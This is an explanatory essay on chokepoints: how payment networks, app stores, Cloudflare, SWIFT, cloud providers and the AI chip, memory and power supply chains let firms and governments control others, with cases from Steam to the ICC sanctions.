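Payment companies usually have no say in what a shop sells, but a shop that cannot take payments has to close. A card payment normally passes from the shop to a payment processor such as Stripe, then to an acquiring bank, which collects the money for the shop, and then to a card network such as Mastercard or Visa. Each firm must follow the rules of the next firm in the chain.

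In April 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked the game stores Steam and itch.io to ban *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. On 11 July, according to 404 Media, the group published a letter urging PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Discover, Paysafe and the Japan Credit Bureau to stop processing payments for stores that hosted games with rape, incest or child abuse themes. On 15 July Steam, which Valve owns, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and blamed payment processors and financial institutions. On 23 July itch.io hid every game marked as sexually explicit from its search and browse pages.

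Dodds reports in *Financial companies shouldn’t be in this position* that the purge affected more than 20,000 titles, including *Mouthwashing*, a horror game that critics had praised.

The two stores reacted differently because they admit games differently. Valve approves each game's page before it appears, so it could pick out particular games. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than two million product pages and did not trust their tags to be accurate. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained that it had therefore hidden the whole category while it checked. This meant hiding far more than it needed to. It removed some pages permanently, but it only hid most of the games, and people who owned a hidden game could still download it.

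The company also wrote that it was small and had "limited ability to 'push back'". Losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many of its creators, including those who had never made a sexual game. Suppose sexual games bring in 1% of a store's sales. If keeping them carries a 2% chance of losing all payments, a store that cares only about expected sales will drop them. A payment company can therefore change what a store sells even if it is unlikely to carry out its threat.

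Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), stating that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had gone to the processors and their banks instead. Valve told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to distribute legal games. According to Valve's statement, quoted in TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship*, the processors rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to its brand.

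Both accounts could be literally true. Mastercard may never have judged any game, and the processors may have enforced its rule more strictly than it asked because they feared losing access to its network. But PC Gamer describes the rule as being about damage to the brand, which a lawful game can cause. If Valve reported the exchange accurately, being legal was not enough to keep a game on sale.

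By 1 August itch.io had begun restoring free adult games to its search results, though it expected paid ones to take much longer, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025). It also stopped using Stripe for adult content and approached other processors. A store can switch processors with some effort, but the new one will usually connect it to the same card networks, whose rules still apply. This makes the networks closer to being a chokepoint than the processors.

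### Gateways to AI models

Payment companies have also affected AI. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* lists image-generation models on the hosting site Civitai among the material these companies marginalised. People had used the models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, so unlike many of the hidden games, the models had caused real harm. The payment companies exerted pressure in a similar way in both cases, through a site that relied on receiving payments.

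Hosting sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face distribute open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Hugging Face lets developers upload models freely, sorts and recommends them, and can take them down. Its control over a popular model is fairly weak, however, because anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere and it will work just as well. After a takedown, the developer would still lose its page, its place in the site's search results and the links from other people's software. For an unknown developer, losing that visibility could matter more than losing the storage.

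Much AI use requires no download because users send requests to a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The model's developer can change or withdraw the service. Researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Brookings attributes this to lock-in. For instance, when OpenAI changed the interfaces to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

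Those two shares imply that closed models earn about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Customers may pay the difference because switching is hard or because they think closed models are better, but the shares don't show which. Contrary to Brookings, the UnPopulist essay argues that models are increasingly interchangeable and that much of the value lies in the user's own data and context. An application that keeps that data and context in its own files can change models more easily than one whose developers have spent months adjusting it to one model's behaviour.

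The large cloud operators also sell access to models, including those of other companies. According to Brookings, three of them control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity, though that is not their share of model sales. A business that already keeps its data with one of them can add a model under its existing contract and security arrangements. If it buys directly from the developer, where that is possible, it has to negotiate a new contract and check security again. That takes time, but it does not cut the developer off from its customers as removal from the App Store would.

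Assistants built into phones are harder to avoid. A user can install a rival assistant in a minute, often for free, but the phone's operating system controls whether it can respond to a button, see what is on the screen or act inside other apps. The main drawback of switching is therefore the loss of these functions.

The DMA has begun to change this. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, developers can now ask Apple for access to functions it had reserved for its own apps, such as setting off alarms. In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify how Alphabet, Google's parent company, must share search data and let other AI services work with its systems. The Commission is also considering whether some AI services should count as "virtual assistants" under the DMA.

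### Crawlers and agents

AI companies also need access to other people's websites, to collect text and to let agents carry out tasks. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone, but following it is voluntary. Cloudflare can enforce an owner's wishes because traffic passes through its network before reaching the site. In July 2025 it began asking owners of new sites whether to admit AI crawlers, with blocking as the default. It also started testing a system that lets owners charge crawlers for each page.

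Cloudflare held about 40% of the identifiable addresses behind the million most popular domains in the February 2026 count, so its settings matter to any company that wants to read the web. A site owner who dislikes those settings can change them or move to a rival, but a company that crawls the site must go through whichever provider the owner has chosen. If it is blocked, it can negotiate with the site, buy the text from someone else or disguise its crawler as a human visitor. Developers face much the same problem with app stores, where the phone's owner has already chosen the store.

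This gives small publishers some bargaining power they lacked under robots.txt. It also gives Cloudflare influence over which AI companies can collect data cheaply, since many site owners never change the default settings. The same filters can block an AI agent that a customer has sent to compare prices or book a ticket, even though the site's owner might have welcomed the sale.

### What happened when rivals got in

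Gateways benefit users. Few people can inspect an app's code before installing it, and a store that checks each app once saves every user from trying. The malicious skills on the agent registry ClawHub illustrate what can happen when anyone may publish. In the EU, Apple also bars App Store apps from sending users under 13 to a website to pay, and requires a parent or guardian to be involved for those under 18. A single store with good search also saves users time.

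Apple told MacRumors (2025) that the DMA has brought "less security, less privacy", and warns that someone distributing harmful apps from a website could go unnoticed for a long time. But Apple still checks apps from rival stores, so the EU's experience cannot show what would happen without its review. It also doesn't show that the review works well, and Wolters Kluwer points out that Apple's own engineers have compared the App Store's defences to a butter knife in a gunfight.

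Android is more open than Apple's iOS, and for years Google maintained that it already complied with the DMA because users could install apps from outside its store. Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* finds that Alphabet changed this position in its latest compliance report. In *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?*, the digital-rights group EDRi complains that Google is copying Apple's controls on Android and that both companies charge for them. Google may have good security reasons for adding checks, but they also give it more control over which apps users can install.

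*A Study of the Impact of Reduced Commission Rates in Europe* (2025), published on Apple's developer site, examined what developers did after they moved to lower-commission terms. According to MacRumors' account, the lower commissions did not lead to lower App Store prices.

That result is unsurprising for products that cost nothing to supply, such as extra lives in a game. The price that brings in the most revenue also earns the developer the most money, whether it keeps 70% or 85% of that revenue after commission. The developer therefore has no reason to change the price when the commission falls, and keeps more of the money. A lower commission makes a lower price more profitable only when each sale has a cost, as with a music service that pays royalties.

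The study is good evidence that cutting commissions does not quickly make apps cheaper, but weak evidence that commissions do no harm. Higher earnings could lead developers to make apps that were not worth making before, and those apps would take longer to appear. The study also looked at developers paying Apple less, not at stores competing with one another.

There are some signs of competition. The Commission reports that Aptoide, the Epic Games Store and AltStore have opened on Apple's devices and are expanding what they offer. Smaller browsers and search engines, including Ecosia and DuckDuckGo, gained users after phones began offering people a choice. The Commission is judging its own law, but it acknowledges that users may find services less seamless and that some stakeholders complain that gatekeepers are sidestepping their obligations. Brazil has also allowed rival iPhone stores,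 and Mendes (2026) reports in *AltStore PAL now available in Brazil* that AltStore's version became available there in June 2026.

Even where the security argument is right, it can justify checking apps and removing dangerous ones, but it does much less to justify a percentage commission, because the cost of checking an app does not double when its sales do. Apple says its commissions reflect the many ways it creates value for developers, which is a defence based on what the App Store is worth to them rather than what it costs to run. Similarly, payment companies need to control fraud, but the dispute over Steam concerned lawful games that buyers wanted to pay for.

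## How holding a chokepoint becomes control over others

The card networks could influence what Steam sold because a store can hardly operate without them. Many companies with an equally large share of some market have no such influence, because a large share gives a company control over others only when several further conditions hold.

### What control requires besides market share

To control others through a chokepoint, a company has to be able to tell its users apart. An Ethereum validator that accepts a builder's block commits to it before seeing the transactions inside, so it cannot refuse a particular one. Builders and relays can, because they see the contents.

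The holder of a chokepoint also has to be able to refuse one user without refusing the rest. An electricity utility that wanted to silence one website would have to cut power to a whole data centre, losing its income and harming hundreds of other customers, so few people would believe the threat. By contrast, a domain registry can remove a single name, and an email host can close a single mailbox.

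The holder of a chokepoint controls a user only if the user can't switch to a substitute in time. A company that needs three months to change banks is still under its bank's control if it would run out of money two weeks after being cut off.

Finally, the company must want to refuse service, or someone must be able to force it to. Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer by choice, but most companies would rather keep a paying customer. Much of the power at a chokepoint therefore belongs to whoever can give orders to its owner. A government can often give such orders even when the customer is abroad, if it has a jurisdictional hook (a legal ground such as the company's nationality or the location of its machines).

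### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how governments use chokepoints. It starts from preferential attachment and network effects, through which businesses looking for efficiency built hubs in finance and communications. Governments later discovered that they could use these hubs.

A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The government can also limit or punish other people's use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". A large trading country can ordinarily close its own market or withhold its own goods, but a government with a hub can interfere in dealings between two other countries.

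Farrell and Newman argue that to control others through a hub, a government needs both authority over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that can demand data or order a disconnection. A government with only one of these is more limited. The EU has authority over many important companies, but its privacy laws restrict the data that internet providers may keep, and its divided decision-making makes it slow to impose financial penalties. The institutions that the United States can use for this purpose include export controls, which now cover AI chips.

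Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch internet traffic but was poorly placed to cut people off from the internet. Most large online companies were American, but successive US governments had promised to leave online business largely alone and were urging other countries to do the same. In a rare exception, a US official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance during the 2009 protests in Iran.

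The United States showed much less restraint about surveillance. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data where undersea cables reach the American coast. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) explains that this exposed Brazil because most of its traffic to Europe went through the United States. The only direct cable between South America and Europe had less than a tenth of the capacity of the cables between the United States and Europe. According to an NSA slide, traffic between Brazil and Iran also went through the United States. The programme cost $189 million in 2011, and by 2012 it was processing 60 million foreign emails a day.

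### SWIFT and Iran

SWIFT, a cooperative owned by banks, carries payment instructions between banks but does not hold the money. Each message identifies the banks involved, so SWIFT can disconnect one bank without affecting the others.

Banks created SWIFT to avoid depending on a competitor's system. In the early 1970s they sent payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The New York bank now called Citibank developed a replacement and hoped to profit from it. Its rivals in Europe and the United States founded SWIFT in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. SWIFT carried its first message in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

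In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to admit a wider range of institutions. The ruling limited SWIFT's power to turn banks away, but as a result more of them came to depend on one network, which made that network more useful to governments.

Governments first wanted to use SWIFT for surveillance. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the data. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which gave the Treasury strong grounds to claim jurisdiction. The programme stayed secret until 2006. European politicians protested, but Farrell and Newman report that the EU's dominant coalition quietly approved, as long as the United States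 shared what it found.

Governments later used SWIFT to cut off Iranian institutions. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. On 30 January 2012, the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran wrote to SWIFT, accusing it of helping Iran pay for a nuclear weapons programme. Three days later, a US Senate committee approved wording that would have let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT. In March, the EU banned companies from providing financial messaging to listed Iranian institutions. About six weeks after the letter, SWIFT, which has to obey EU law, disconnected the listed institutions, including Iran's central bank.

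In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Iran's case fits that definition well because restoring access to SWIFT became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations and a key part of the 2015 agreement. Iranian banks regained access in early 2016, almost four years after losing it.

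In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving Iran. This time the EU was opposed. SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had suggested that the United States might struggle to act alone against united European opposition, because SWIFT is in Belgium. The outcome suggests that SWIFT's location mattered less than they thought, probably because its member banks need access to dollars.

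### Domain seizures, shutdowns and WikiLeaks

Laura DeNardis, who studies internet governance, examined three early ways of using internet infrastructure to control information: seizing domain names, shutting down networks and withdrawing services from WikiLeaks.

In November 2010 the US immigration and customs agency, ICE, announced that it had seized 82 domain names from sites it accused of selling counterfeit goods or distributing pirated work. Under court warrants, the American company that runs .com redirected the names to a government notice. The sites' servers could be anywhere, because US jurisdiction rested on the registry being American. One name belonged to Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, and the government returned it just over a year later without bringing charges. A blog can register a new name in minutes, but readers who know only the old one may never find it.

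Trademark owners can use the same system without going to court. Under ICANN's dispute policy, an arbitrator decides whether someone registered a name to sell it to the owner of a similar trademark. Post (2015), in *Internet Infrastructure IP Censorship*, points out that the arbitrators cannot award damages or punish anyone. Their only means of enforcement is control of the domain name system, which is enough because the dispute is over the name itself.

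Network shutdowns are much less precise. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect during mass protests, and service returned after about five days. That August, BART, a rail operator in the San Francisco area, switched off mobile phone service in several stations for about three hours to disrupt a protest. BART could not tell protesters from commuters, so it disconnected them all, and campaigners petitioned the US communications regulator. Such a shutdown can still work, but whoever orders it has to accept the harm to people it was not aimed at.

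Several companies stopped serving WikiLeaks in 2010, though no court had ordered them to. WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables on 28 November. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 1 December, after staff of Senator Joe Lieberman had contacted the company. Amazon said it did so because WikiLeaks had breached its terms. The next day EveryDNS, which published the site's address, ended its service because attacks on WikiLeaks were endangering its other customers. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had all stopped handling donations by 7 December.

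WikiLeaks easily replaced its hosting and domain name. It was back under a Swiss name within about a day, and volunteers soon put copies on more than a thousand other sites. Card payments were much harder to restore. In April 2013, more than two years after the cut-off, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local partner of the card networks to resume processing for the company that collected WikiLeaks' donations. Musiani's *A Decentralized Domain Name System?* describes how losing the domain also prompted talk of a rival to the DNS root. No rival replaced it, which is unsurprising, since a second root is of little use unless most people's computers consult it.

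### Microsoft, Nayara and the International Criminal Court

A company can also end up applying one government's law to a customer in another country. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft, an American company with large operations in Europe, suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled on the merits.

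The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, has faced pressure for much longer. The United States has never joined it. On 6 February 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which allows sanctions on people involved in the court's cases against citizens of countries that have not accepted its authority. Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, was the first person sanctioned. American companies generally need a licence to serve anyone on the sanctions list.

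That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. He moved to Proton, a Swiss email provider, and his British bank accounts were also blocked, according to heise online's *Criminal Court*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that nothing the company had done amounted to ending its services to the court, according to *Life under sanctions*. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites another account, in which Microsoft said the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

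Smith's denial is about the court, so it could be true even if Microsoft closed one person's account. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* describes events in roughly this way, reporting that Microsoft stayed in touch with the court while "disconnecting" Khan to keep other services running. It is still unclear who closed the mailbox, but the prosecutor lost his while the rest of the court kept theirs. This ability to cut off one person makes an email host more useful for sanctions than a power company.

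On 18 August 2026 the United States then added the president of the International Criminal Court, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer to its sanctions list, and gave companies until 17 September to wind up dealings with them, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026). On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple the court's "ability to operate". Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions cut the court off from dollars, US financial services and US technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it.

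The technology part was less complete than that suggests. The Treasury issued four licences on the same day. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), one allows the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days, until early April 2027, and another exempts information technology services. *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a Dutch newspaper's report that American firms may keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. It also quotes the State Department as saying that it often grants exemptions that serve US economic and security interests.

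The exemption resembles the ones that Farrell and Newman describe in earlier sanctions on Iran, which let technology companies keep people there online. But it weakens their view that the United States lacked the institutions to cut foreigners off from online services. The government could have done so under sanctions law but chose not to, and the Treasury can withdraw the exemption without a new law from Congress.

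Others acted before any order required them to. The court and the French insurer AXA parted before the October sanctions because both feared that AXA would have to stop serving it, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC breekt met AXA om mogelijke VS-sancties* (2026). *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that Dutch and German journalists surveyed 100 non-profit organisations and found that at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court. These groups often help to find witnesses and evidence, so their withdrawal could damage cases even if every American software company keeps serving the court.

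The court's defenders have limited legal tools. Three of its judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions against them and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The EU also has a "blocking statute", which can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions. Quell (2026), in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*, notes that the statute might protect European staff but that nobody is sure it covers the court, which is an international body. Using the statute would also force banks to choose between breaking European law and risking American penalties.

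### How long substitutes take

Using a chokepoint may eventually destroy it, because each cut-off gives the target, and anyone who fears being next, a reason to build a substitute. If they build substitutes quickly, a government that wants to keep its power should rarely cut anyone off.

The ICC's switch away from Microsoft supports this objection. By late 2025 the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. Three staff members told Quell that the court had moved off Microsoft earlier in 2026. It therefore completed the switch within 16 months of the first reports about Khan's email, and before the United States sanctioned the court as an institution.

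Money was harder for the International Criminal Court to deal with than software. The deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, said the court had found emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and it paid staff months in advance in case payroll failed, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). The court can change its office software by retraining its own staff, but to pay people it needs banks that will accept its money and other banks that will deal with those banks.

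Physical infrastructure can take even longer. Brazil had been planning a new direct cable to Europe since 2012, and the Snowden leak in 2013 made it more urgent. The cable, EllaLink, opened in 2021. According to Ortiz Freuler, each of its four fibre pairs can carry 78 times as much as the old cable. It gives Brazilian traffic a fast route that avoids the American coast, although messages to servers in the United States still have to go there.

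Attempts to replace SWIFT have struggled most. After the 2018 disconnection, France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without dollars or ordinary bank transfers. It completed one transaction, for medical goods in 2020, and closed in 2023. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians discussed cutting it off from SWIFT. When the EU had seven Russian banks disconnected in March 2022, the system worked inside Russia, but few foreign banks had joined and Russia could not make them use it.

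SWIFT is a more encouraging example for builders of substitutes, because it kept banks from becoming dependent on Citibank. But its founders included many of the banks that needed to communicate with each other, and Citibank's system had not yet become the standard. Even so, it took until about 2000 for nearly all the major institutions to join, and SWIFT itself became another hub.

Using a chokepoint therefore does erode the power it gives, but often more slowly than the objection implies. The sanctions on Iran produced a bargaining advantage within a few years, well before anyone had a working alternative to SWIFT. A government that cares mostly about its current dispute has little reason to hold back to preserve power it might otherwise lose in 15 years.

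Holding back might not preserve that power anyway. Komaitis (2026), in *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border*, argues that governments are keeping data at home and building national clouds because they cannot rule out a future cut-off, whether or not one has happened. Some of the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Komaitis cites the laws on storing data locally that followed the Snowden disclosures, but those disclosures revealed surveillance that had already taken place, so it is hard to tell how far the laws were a response to that surveillance and how far they came from fear of future action.

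A substitute must also be out of the same government's reach, and being based abroad does not guarantee that. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the ICC in September 2026 for fear of American sanctions. When the court replaced its insurers and financial providers, it looked for companies with no business in the United States.

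## AI compute: chips, memory and electricity

The International Criminal Court replaced its American office software within 16 months, but replacing the supply chain behind AI chips would probably take more than a decade, because several of its steps each depend on three companies or fewer. An accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, passes through most of these steps before a data centre can use it.

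### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine makes by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. A standard one costs roughly $200 million, and the newest type costs nearly twice as much.

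ASML says it spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing EUV. In 2012 its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought shares in the company and paid for some of the research. Nikon and Canon still make older kinds of lithography machine, but neither sells EUV machines.

Most of the EUV machines that print AI chips belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips other firms design. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025, and Samsung's at 7%. Only Samsung and Intel make chips with comparably fine circuits.

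Japan's Rapidus illustrates how much time and money a newcomer needs. It started in 2022 with government money and technology from IBM, and aims to begin mass production in 2027, which it estimated would cost about ¥5 trillion (more than $30 billion). Even TSMC took four and a half years, from May 2020 to late 2024, to plan its first advanced factory in Arizona and start production there.

A processor also needs memory close by, because an AI model's parameters have to reach it very quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this speed by stacking memory chips and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. Three companies make almost all of it. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 62% of the market in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. Samsung has since won Nvidia's approval for newer products and has probably caught up somewhat. A full-size memory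 factory costs tens of billions of dollars, even for a company that already knows how to make memory. Micron announced one in Idaho in September 2022 and expected its first wafers in 2027.

The next step, advanced packaging, places the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips, and in 2025 it was still sending processors made in Arizona back to Taiwan for packaging. New companies can enter packaging more easily than the other steps. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a $7 billion site in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028.

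Nvidia designs the most widely used accelerators and owns CUDA, the software that makes it hard for developers to switch to other chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's own designs supplying much of the rest. AMD also competes with Nvidia. Designing an accelerator usually costs hundreds of millions of dollars over two or three years, far less than building a chip factory, so more companies can try.

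But most of Nvidia's rivals also buy their manufacturing from TSMC and their memory from the same three companies. A customer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC as much as before. If Google, Amazon and AMD took half of Nvidia's sales, chip design would be much less concentrated, but a fire or blockade in Taiwan would do about as much damage as it would now.

The number of suppliers in a market is also a poor guide to how profitable they are. In the third quarter of 2025, ASML, which had no competitor in EUV, kept 52% of its revenue after the direct costs of production. TSMC kept about 60%, and Nvidia, despite its rivals, kept 73% in its nearest comparable quarter. ASML cannot easily raise prices sharply because it sells to a handful of very large companies that plan their purchases years ahead and helped pay for its research. Nvidia has more customers, who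 are in more of a hurry to buy.

### Memory and packaging limit the total

The most visible shortage in late 2026 is in memory. Multiyear supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of all capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage), according to the market researcher IDC, whose forecast Faisal (2026) reports in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*. Some of those agreements may be with companies outside AI, so AI's share could be less than half. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026, to 1.09 billion, and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million. It expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, 16.5% more than in 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*).

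Phones do not use HBM, but the same manufacturers make both kinds of memory on similar equipment. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory. A modest shift towards AI can therefore cause a large shortage of ordinary memory. A factory that moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM loses 10% of its ordinary memory output and gains only about a third as much HBM.

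Forecasts differ on how long the memory shortage will last. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the HBM shortage to continue until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). IDC expects no relief in the wider memory market until late 2028. Wang (2026) reports projections that prices will keep rising through 2027 (*Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*).

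The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, identifies 93 large AI data centres under construction that will together need about 50 gigawatts (GW), roughly Britain's peak demand. Some have concluded from the report that chips are no longer the main problem. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), for example, describes power grids, not AI chips, as the real bottleneck. An earlier IEA presentation, Kauf's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), listed memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks alongside gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new power lines.

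Buyers wait much longer at some of these steps than at others. The figures for memory, transformers and turbines are IEA estimates reported by the newsletter currentclimatedp in *The IEA Weighs in*. The others come from O'Sullivan's (2026) account of the *World Energy Outlook* in *Data centers and AI*.

| What a developer needs | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| High-end memory | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
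| The data centre itself | 2–3 years |
| A new high-voltage line or substation | 4–6 years |
| A large gas turbine | 5 years |

An input can have a long wait without being the one that limits total compute. For example, a developer that ordered its turbines in 2021 may have power but no chips, while another may have chips in a warehouse but no grid connection. Memory and packaging limit how many accelerators the world can make in a year. Electricity limits where and when companies can use them, though a company can often avoid one region's queue by building elsewhere.

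Memory prices suggest that the worldwide limit still matters. If electricity were the only constraint, AI companies would have little reason to keep bidding for memory they could not switch on. They might be stockpiling it, but doing so for long would be expensive because accelerators lose value quickly as better ones come out. In late 2026, memory is therefore probably the tightest limit on the world's supply of new AI chips, and the grid connection is the tightest limit on many individual sites.

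That order could reverse, because memory makers can add capacity in a few years if they expect demand to last, whereas a region that needs a new power line may wait until the 2030s. Manufacturers of memory, turbines and transformers are wary of overbuilding. According to currentclimatedp, they are expected to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones.

### Electricity as a shortage

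Unlike EUV machines, electricity comes from thousands of companies and is available in almost every country. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the *World Energy Outlook* projects roughly 1,000 by 2030, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That would be about 3% of the world's electricity. But data centres need very large amounts of power in a few places. O'Sullivan reports that in several major markets, the data centres already announced would need more power than the local system supplies at its peak.

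A grid connection has some features of a chokepoint. Usually one company runs the grid in an area, so a finished data centre cannot switch to another. But a developer that has not yet chosen a site can compare dozens of regions. Grid companies also have less freedom than Apple or Nvidia to choose their customers, since regulators usually approve their charges and require them to treat applicants alike. These rules make it harder for a grid company to benefit by delaying a particular AI company, though it can still keep all applicants waiting.

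Much of the delay comes from how grid companies handle applications. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, including wind farms, batteries and large users such as data centres. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them, almost two-thirds, in the near term. With a flexible connection, a data centre might start early if it agrees to use less power, or switch to batteries, on the few days when the grid is full. Such changes could shorten the grid queue, but similar changes to how ASML handles orders could not create a second supplier of its machines.

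Some applications in the queue for grid connections are duplicates. A place in the queue is valuable and applying costs little compared with building, so developers often apply in several regions for a data centre they intend to build once. The duplicates lengthen the queue, which gives other developers more reason to apply early.

Some developers try to avoid the grid by generating their own power. In the United States, they plan to build 47 GW of gas-fired plants at data centres, according to Kauf, and the IEA's satellite tracking shows that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A plant needs spare generators if it has to keep running when one fails, and the IEA calculates that this means building 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

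Data centres that generate their own electricity from gas depend on turbine makers instead of the grid company. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large gas turbines, and orders rose 70% in 2025. Turbines are the closest thing to a chokepoint in the electricity supply, but data centres can also use smaller engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Many more firms make these alternatives, though they often cost more.

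### Who gains from the wait

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) use a financial model of data centres in different countries to estimate the cost of delays. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $1.4 million per day of delay. The loss is over 5% of the data centre's total value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less than the delay, and moderate tariffs on its servers would cost about a third as much as the delay.

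Most of the cost of a data centre is computers, which cost about the same everywhere, and comparatively little is power. Countries that can connect a data centre quickly therefore have a large advantage over countries with cheap electricity. In the model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, and Germany, where projects take longest, ranks last. With one extra year of delay, the United States would fall to fifth.

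When each day of delay costs $1.4 million, a developer has good reason to overpay for anything that shortens the wait. A large transformer costs several million dollars, so paying double would still be worthwhile if it arrived a week sooner. The IEA finds that financial markets now link the value of turbine makers, electrical equipment makers and some nuclear companies more closely to AI, but it finds no such effect for the energy sector as a whole. Investors seem to expect the profit to go to companies that sell the scarce equipment rather than those that sell electricity.

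Anyone who already has a grid connection also gains. Some Bitcoin miners spent years finding sites with plenty of cheap power, and AI companies will now pay more for those sites than mining earns. Large technology companies can hold places in several grid queues and order turbines before they know where they will use them, which small companies can rarely afford. The shortage can therefore concentrate ownership of data centres even if no electricity supplier has much power over the owners.

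Data centre owners often ask for a larger grid connection than they first need, and if the grid company builds for demand that never arrives, households could end up paying part of the cost. The IEA says that data centres need not raise electricity prices, and that in places with spare capacity they can even lower them by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. The effect on prices depends largely on how regulators divide these costs among customers.

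### Export controls

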